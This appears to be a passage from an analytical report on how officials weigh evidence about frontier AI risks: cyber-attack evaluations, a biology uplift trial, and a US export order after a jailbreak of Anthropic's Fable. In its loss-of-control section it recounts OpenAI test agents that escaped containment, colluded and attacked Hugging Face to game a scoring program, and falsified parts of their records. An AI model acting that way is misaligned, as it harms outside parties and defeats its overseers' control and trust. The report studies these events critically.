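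Other changes were smaller but affected which claims readers could hold the agencies to. The Next Web and CyberScoop both put "months away" in quotation marks and wrote that dangerous models would be publicly available that soon. The official text contains neither the phrase nor any forecast about public release. Ynet's *Intelligence services warn of next-generation AI* quoted the agencies as saying a sentence they had not written. The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity* said that models would "likely" exceed expectations, which a British official could read as a 55% to 75% chance.

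The agencies' own press notices can also make a warning sound stronger. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI would "likely contribute" to the threat from ransomware, the malware that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Its press notice the same day said that AI was "expected to increase" the threat. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), a notice from New Zealand's NCSC, referred to AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at "unprecedented speed and scale", which is stronger than anything in the joint text about what AI could already do. A warning about patching software became a warning about the fall of governments without anyone having to lie. The joint statement was easier to exaggerate than the earlier assessments because it had no probabilities or defined events for a careful reporter to repeat.

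### What the British testers had measured

The agencies could have cited good public evidence. Tests by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that spring had shown rapid progress in AI cyber capabilities. UK AISI says it tracks these capabilities to help governments prepare and works with the NCSC, which turns such findings into advice for businesses.

In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level tasks, each testing a single skill, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

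The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment.

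In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model. This version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The earlier version had finished the 32-step attack in three of ten, but with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The industrial attack is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

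The institute also estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 or 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

The institute gives a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. A year of growth would take that to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

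The institute lists several weaknesses in these estimates. It had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. The institute also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and results from METR, a research non-profit that measures software tasks in a similar way, implied 4.2 months.

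The test results therefore support the weaker of the agencies' two claims about months. If AI's abilities double about every five months, a company that reviews its defences every three years will be relying on plans made for much less capable attackers. But the institute said its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular level or how it would perform against real, defended systems, and the headlines about governments depended on both.

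The reports that dangerous models were still "months away" from the public may have been too optimistic. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.5, and the institute reported in May that the model had finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A model's public version may refuse to help with hacking, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could have done with GPT-5.5.

### A familiar threat at a new speed

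Many commentators saw little new in the warning. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called it "light on details" and mostly a restatement of core advice, and Cybersecurity Dive also found the recommendations familiar. The columnist in The Cipher Brief, who took the warning very seriously, acknowledged that outside experts who had examined the models did not consider them an entirely new threat. He replied that the flaws had always been there, but AI would find them faster and for more people, increasing the potential number of attacks.

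Speed matters even when everything else about an attack is familiar. Suppose a water company installs security updates 14 days after they come out. Attackers can study an update to see which flaw it repairs, then attack companies that have not installed it. If they need 20 days to write a working exploit, the company will have installed the update six days before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts that to two days, the same schedule leaves the company exposed for 12 days after every important update. The NCSC had already written in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days.

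The experts and the columnist can both be right. They disagreed about whether a large change in speed should count as a new threat, and a company would take the same precautions either way. An estimate of how many more successful attacks to expect would help a minister, but neither side offered one.

A more serious challenge is that the new models may not have been as dangerous as their makers claimed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports one version of this argument: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because only weeks had passed and criminals need both time to learn new tools and a way around any safeguards.

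John Strand, who spent 15 years in Five Eyes intelligence and now owns a security company, thought the agencies' own community was still underestimating the problem. He told ClearanceJobs (*Five Eyes Issues Urgent AI Warning*, 2026) that AI was already speeding up many things people treated as theoretical, from choosing targets to breaking in. He has relevant experience, but he also earns his living from demand for cyber security, and he gave no figures.

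Olivia Shen, an AI and national security expert at the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized companies that had spent too little on security were most at risk. Her assessment fits the test results better than most headlines do, because the network Mythos Preview took over was small and badly defended.

### The warning after three and a half months

By early October 2026, the claim that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months had held up well. The July attack on Hugging Face came 14 months after the NCSC had judged such attacks unlikely before 2027. Its source was also unexpected. The Five Eyes agencies had written about "malicious actors" and "adversaries", but the attacking agents belonged to an AI company that was testing them.

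It is much harder to say whether frontier AI has "fundamentally" transformed attack and defence. A single break-in does not show that it has, and the agencies never said what evidence would. They could have written, for example, that criminals would likely use AI to break into a hospital or a water company by June 2027, with no human help after the first instruction. Investigators might argue about individual cases, but if no such break-in had happened by then, that would count against the forecast.

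No AI model has brought down a government, so the prediction in the headlines has not come true. The agencies never made that prediction. Nobody specified how many months it covered, so there is no date by which it will have failed.

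## Biological weapons and loss of control: advice where there is little record

Criminals attack company networks every day, so analysts can compare a warning about AI-enabled hacking with a long record of attacks. Governments also receive advice about two dangers that have almost no record. One is the use of an AI model to make a biological weapon, which has never happened as far as the public knows. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot bring it back under control.

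The best public evidence on biological weapons is a laboratory experiment that found little effect but was too small to rule out a serious one. The best public evidence on loss of control is an accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Warnings about biological weapons

British officials were cautious at first. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit rather than a statement of policy, described the effect of existing models on biological and chemical risks as limited. Officials expected the risk to grow, but they could not tell whether a model gave a would-be attacker anything that a web search did not, because studies had not yet controlled for this. They also admitted that they had concentrated on evidence for risks, although some experts thought the risks were overstated.

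Some people in the industry made bolder claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024). No such attack is publicly known, but this does not prove him wrong, because he said only that AI could enable one.

In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for "weapons research" (CNN, 2025). In a speech on 13 October 2026, quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he called AI-enabled biological weapons "not yet realised" but said this was the misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight". He worried that unskilled people might obtain dangerous knowledge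 if models' safeguards failed, and that AI might generate new pathogens.

By "greatest weight", McCallum could have meant that this misuse was the most likely or the most harmful, and he gave no probability. He was more exact about MI5's finding that terrorists were "seeking to exploit" AI to improve their methods of attack. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) summarises this as terrorists "already exploiting" AI, which loses the difference between trying and succeeding. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities", in a phrase from CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

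One of the few published probabilities comes from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The increase assumes that a model that does well on the test would also be of real help to someone in a laboratory.

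### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though not a dangerous virus.

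The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. This estimate also deserves less weight than the main result, because the researchers added the analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones.

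Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both figures were far too high, so they had overrated the novices as well as the models. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27/12), and the trial does not rule that out, because the 95% interval for the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose a minister thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally probable. A trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second, so the probability of a doubling after such a result is

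0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The actual counts, with the AI group slightly behind, would lower it somewhat further. She should worry less than before, but not much less.

The study's design could overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find materials and make the separate steps work together. But novices may be poor at recognising a model's mistakes, so a skilled group might gain more from the same model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users lost confidence in AI over the weeks.

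The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Developers had released newer models by the time the study came out in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### "High" as a precaution

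In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out long tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it applied the label as a precaution and added extra safeguards.

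This is compatible with the trial, because Hong and colleagues were estimating how much AI helps an average novice, while OpenAI was deciding whether to switch on safeguards before it knew the answer. Under the decision rule, a safeguard that imposes little burden is worth having even when the probability of harm is low. But the label is easy for people outside the company to misread. A briefing that said "OpenAI rates its model High for biological weapons" would be accurate but would omit how little evidence supported the rating.

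In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial did not study well-resourced attackers, so its results for novices neither support nor contradict the first judgement.

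The companies are rating their own products, and it is hard to guess which way this biases them. A low rating lets a company sell a model with fewer restrictions, but a high rating advertises how powerful the model is.

### MI5 on loss of control

The British discussion paper of 2023 said that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others feared that it could be permanent and catastrophic. In his October 2025 speech, McCallum said that MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier", by which he meant future risks from autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. He mentioned the danger of "hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

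Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, then put down a question for debate in January 2026, asking what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable, given the "warning" from MI5. He quoted the words about autonomous systems but not the disclaimer, which made a proposal to study a risk sound like a finding that the risk existed. The House of Lords Library restored the caveats in its briefing for the debate. It told peers that the experts thought AI systems could not yet undermine human control, and that experts disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk.

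In October 2026, by which time a related accident had occurred, McCallum devoted more of his speech to the subject. He said that people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are", and that the possibility deserved serious attention, including in MI5. He again gave no probability for it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The company ran many copies of the models, known as agents, with fewer safeguards than its public products. It intended them to work alone and without internet access.

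In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed the incident. On 8 July, some agents began leaving messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human directing them to do so. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

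Many of the exercises were impossible. Of the 898, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents had found a way to work out the hidden codes without solving anything, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they had obtained the codes.

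Before they took part, some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and arguably unauthorised. Some also dropped their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. In the meantime, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

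### How much one accident proves

The attack showed that AI agents can get around the barriers meant to contain them, work together and attack an outside company without instructions, and that a leading developer may not notice for days. Both had been theoretical until then. McCallum's words about systems that "evade human oversight and control" now described an actual event. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

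The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take power from people. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and given them exercises they could not solve. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' aims did not go beyond the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once it understood what was happening.

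No one can calculate a reliable rate of such behaviour from the attack either. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But most of the others never used the message board, and 58% of the 1,200 that did joined the attack. The 700 were also copies of a few models and read each other's messages, so they don't count as anywhere near 700 independent observations.

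OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's reports. If this claim is right, the danger is greatest inside the companies, during tests of models that outsiders have not seen.

The investigators had better evidence than intelligence analysts usually get. They could read the agents' reasoning, whereas American analysts could not question Curveball. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also had to have AI agents read most of the material, and they said these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the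 attacking agents had falsified small parts of the record.

### Forecasts that differ by a factor of 160

Before the attack, informed people disagreed widely about where AI might lead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

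For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. After long discussion, neither group moved much towards the other. Choosing participants this way exaggerates how divided experts are in general, but a minister could easily have two advisers who disagree this much.

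Averaging the two estimates does not solve her problem. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is √(0.2 × 0.0012), or about 1.5%. A precaution worth taking only if the risk exceeds 5% would be justified under the ordinary average but not under the geometric one.

The two groups disagreed largely about timing. The sceptics put the probability of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

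### Acting on thin evidence

Wasil and colleagues list several assumptions about future AI, including that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They argue that the government should prepare for these to be true without waiting for proof, because many leading researchers find them plausible. They warn that scientists might agree only when an emergency is dangerously close. In one of their scenarios from 2024, staff at an AI company fear that a new model will soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure research environment. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the secure research environment that OpenAI was keeping them in.

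This is a good argument for making plans, but a poor one for assuming that the worst will happen. Plausibility is a low standard, and different worst cases can call for opposite policies. A government has a reason to slow its AI companies down if it fears losing control of AI, and a reason to speed them up if it fears that a hostile state will get ahead. An adviser who assumes the worst about both dangers therefore has no way to choose between the two policies.

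The obvious reply is that a government should buy better evidence before it does anything expensive. Suppose a ban costs 40 and would avert a loss of 500, as in the water-company example, and a minister thinks the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Her average estimate is about 10%, so an immediate ban has an expected net gain of about 10. If a study could first tell her which figure was right, she would impose the ban only in the dangerous case, and her expected gain would be

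0.5 × (0.2 × 500 − 40) = 30

The study is therefore worth up to 20, but the disaster may happen while she waits. If a fraction *f* of the danger falls within the study period, her expected gain from waiting drops to 30 − 50*f*, so waiting is better only if *f* is below about 40%.

The calculation overstates the study's value by assuming that it gives a clear answer in time. The laboratory trial's answer was neither clear nor timely. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 900 novices, almost six times as many as took part, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of such low odds. It would also have to be repeated as the models improved. Evidence may also fail to persuade people. The forecasters in the 2024 study looked for questions that might change their minds and would be answered by 2030. They expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point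 gap between them.

The two sides are closer on practical measures than on principle. Wasil and colleagues want the government to interview developers' staff regularly, place auditors inside AI companies, set up a hotline and run emergency drills. Most of these measures are far less burdensome than a ban, and many would produce the evidence that the other side wants.

Loss of control is hard to study in a randomised trial, but investigating smaller accidents can be informative. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents posting on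 a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

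## The Mythos tests and the American export order of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, an American senator told a hearing that Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had broken into almost all of "our classified systems". On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company switched both off for everybody. The people involved gave other reasons for the order, and no public source shows that the supposed break-in prompted it, although several news sites presented it as the reason.

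### How the NSA came to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could repair their own systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month that the National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the users, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers did not have access.

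According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first tried the model on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. The agency has published no results. Almost all public information about the tests on classified systems comes from one senator and one anonymous official.

### From a private briefing to a "breach"

General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, described the tests in private to Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner repeated some of what Rudd had told him at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from research organisations. Nobody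 from the NSA was there to confirm or qualify Warner's statement.

Warner was arguing that the government should test the most advanced models before their release. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he introduced a bill in July to make such tests compulsory. He therefore had a reason to pick the most striking thing Rudd had told him, though it may still be true.

The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June, and the quotation spread widely about a week later. Tom's Hardware repeated it, as did Security Affairs in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, and Henderson, in *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, condensed it into a few lines. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually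 happened* describes how social media turned the quotation into news of an attack on the NSA.

| Step | The claim at this point | What was lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| Rudd to Warner, in private | Known only through Warner | Any conditions that Rudd attached are unknown |
| Warner at the hearing, 11 June | Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours | Lost: which systems, what access and tools the testers had, and what counted as breaking in |
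| The Economist, 14 June | The same words, quoted accurately | No caveats, which the journalist later called a mistake |
| Tom's Hardware | The systems belonged to the NSA | Added: an owner for "our" systems, and a link to the export order |
| Security Affairs | The remark came from an Intelligence Committee hearing | Added: the wrong committee, and a headline that states the claim as fact |
| Mishra, 21 June | Mythos broke into "all" NSA classified systems | Lost: "almost" in the headline, and any mention of a test. Added: the word "breach" |
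| Social media users, 20–21 June | "NSA confirms a breach" | Added: an official confirmation that the NSA never gave |
| Henderson | The test took place on 11 June and explains the shutdown | Added: the date of the hearing as the date of the test, and a cause for the order |

Later reports dropped the word "almost" and named the wrong committee, but the most important information was missing before any journalist heard the claim. Even an accurate report would not have told readers what Mythos did. In 2002, the caveats about Iraq's weapons were at least in a classified document that members of Congress could read. If Rudd gave Warner any caveats about Mythos, the public has never seen them.

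### What the corrections establish

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, wrote the article that quoted Warner. On 21 June, he said on X that it "would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out caveats.

Two days later, an American official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had found some weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found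 flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stressed the same distinction.

The difference between finding a weakness in a system and breaking into it matters a good deal. Suppose the agencies tested ten systems and Mythos found a weakness in nine of them on the first afternoon, but the testers could use only two of those weaknesses to get in that day, and some of the others never gave them access. "Almost all, in hours" would then be true of finding weaknesses but not of breaking in. These numbers are invented, but someone describing a technical test to a senator could easily turn one claim into the other.

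The official said that finding weaknesses quickly did not show that Mythos had broken in, but did not say that it had failed to. Both accounts may be right if Warner and the official were describing different systems, or if the break-ins came later. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim. It also fits UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a weakly defended network once someone had given it access.

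People online also claimed that the NSA's testers had started with access to the classified networks, though no official has publicly confirmed this. Starting with access would be ordinary for such a test, and it would make the result less alarming, since an outside attacker would have to get in first.

Some of the corrections also became more definite as they were repeated. Joshi had guessed at the conditions of the test, but *AI Red Teaming*, an article by the security vendor Kiteworks, states as fact that Mythos worked with other tools inside a replica of the NSA's environment. Neither Joshi nor the official had mentioned a replica. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* could leave a hurried reader thinking that nothing had happened. Joshi had rejected the idea of a breach, but he had not withdrawn the quotation, and the official confirmed soon afterwards that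 the tests had found real weaknesses.

### Amazon's warning

On 9 June, two days before the hearing, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking, among other things. Mythos 5 itself remained restricted to selected partners.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reported that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials reportedly encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a similar account from the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder reports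 that five other companies also helped to trigger the order.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. An investor doesn't usually invite the government to restrict a company it partly owns, so Amazon's warning deserves somewhat more trust than a rival's would. Jassy may not have wanted or expected the government to act as it did, however.

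The advisory channel was very short. The finding went from a company's researchers to their chief executive, then to the White House and the Treasury, and the Commerce Department issued an order the next day. Anthropic says the American government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Those testers could have told ministers and officials whether the bypass was unusual, but it is not known whether anybody asked them. The NSA's role is also unclear. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration which agencies judge a model's risk and what role the NSA has. Warner sits on the committee that oversees the NSA, so if he had to ask, few people outside the administration are likely to have known.

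### What Anthropic saw of the evidence

The fullest account of the order comes from Anthropic, which received it. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of 12 June, gives its side of an ongoing dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

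Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

However, Anthropic also says it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. This was probably Amazon's report, since Katie Moussouris, a cyber-security expert, reviewed that report at Anthropic's request. The written evidence therefore seems to have come from Amazon, and the government apparently never put in writing which finding it relied on or why it thought the finding serious. That made the decision hard to contest, because Anthropic had to guess which finding to answer.

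Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. Moussouris agreed that the order was wildly disproportionate and said that Amazon had described a technique used by defenders. Most commentators had not seen the report, but Moussouris had, at Anthropic's request.

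### Why the order was about nationality

A bypass works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, so nationality seems a strange basis for restricting access. The most likely reason is that the government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to a Politico passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026), the administration used these controls to stop foreign nationals from using the models without a licence, even inside the United States. A law firm's note on Mondaq calls this the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

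The order covered every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, a problem that officials may not have considered. According to The Decoder, the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. By 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

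The focus on foreigners has a second possible explanation. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the list alarmed American officials because it included a South Korean telecommunications company they believed had links to China. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* named the company as SK Telecom. A passage from Wired on Slashdot suggests that this worry came first and that Amazon's warning added to it. SK Telecom denied any ties to China, and a person close to Anthropic told Wired that Anthropic considered the two matters separate.

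The Post's report also changed as others repeated it. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, wrote that the administration had once considered export controls because of the list. Asia Business Daily went further in *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, writing that the government had made its decision after reviewing the list, which suggests that the list led to the decision.

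The order also took Mythos 5 away from foreign partners whom Anthropic had selected, which supports the Korean explanation. A way past Fable's safeguards is a reason to restrict Fable, but it does little to explain the restriction on Mythos 5. A fear that Mythos might reach China through one of those partners would explain it. But an official in a hurry might also have wanted to cover both versions of the same model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

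### The case for acting

The government's defenders say that it tried persuasion first. David Sacks, previously the administration's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that the order was a last resort. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. These details come from Fortune (2026). Anthropic's statement called the order a misunderstanding and notably did not mention these requests.

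Officials could also rely on Anthropic's own judgement. The company had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous to release. Fable was the same model with safeguards, so only the safeguards kept the public from those abilities. Two days after Fable's launch, a major technology company told the government that it had got past some of them. Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. Officials who waited for proof that this bypass led to something worse might not get it until an attack had succeeded.

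The action was also meant to be temporary. Sacks said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable could return as soon as possible. A short suspension does much less harm than a permanent ban, and it can be worthwhile if most of the danger comes in the days before a fix.

In the decision rule p × L × r > C, however, the two sides disagreed most about *r*, the share of the loss that a precaution would avert. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000. If removing Fable would avert half of the loss, the order is worth 10. If attackers could get nearly the same help from GPT-5.5, and removing Fable would avert only 1% of the loss, the order is worth 0.2. More than 100 cyber-security specialists made this argument in a letter to the government, writing that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

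Many of those who signed said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits, so they knew from experience what the alternatives could do. As for the order's drawbacks, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws between April and late May, which the software's owners could then repair. IBTimes UK wrote that some American partners kept their access to the preview version, so defenders did not lose all access. But according to Straight Arrow, UK AISI, a leading state tester, lost access to Mythos and could no longer examine the model in dispute. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

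On the public evidence, the government had good reason to look urgently at Amazon's finding, but much weaker reason to issue such a broad order. It may have had secret evidence that would change this assessment, but Anthropic says it was not given any.

Bad relations between the administration and Anthropic may have played some part. The two had been quarrelling over the company's limits on military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The Decoder, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reported that officials were annoyed by what they saw as a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's handling of Fable. Some outside commentary was also unsympathetic to the company, including *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026), which Lawfare published a week after the order.

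### Eighteen days

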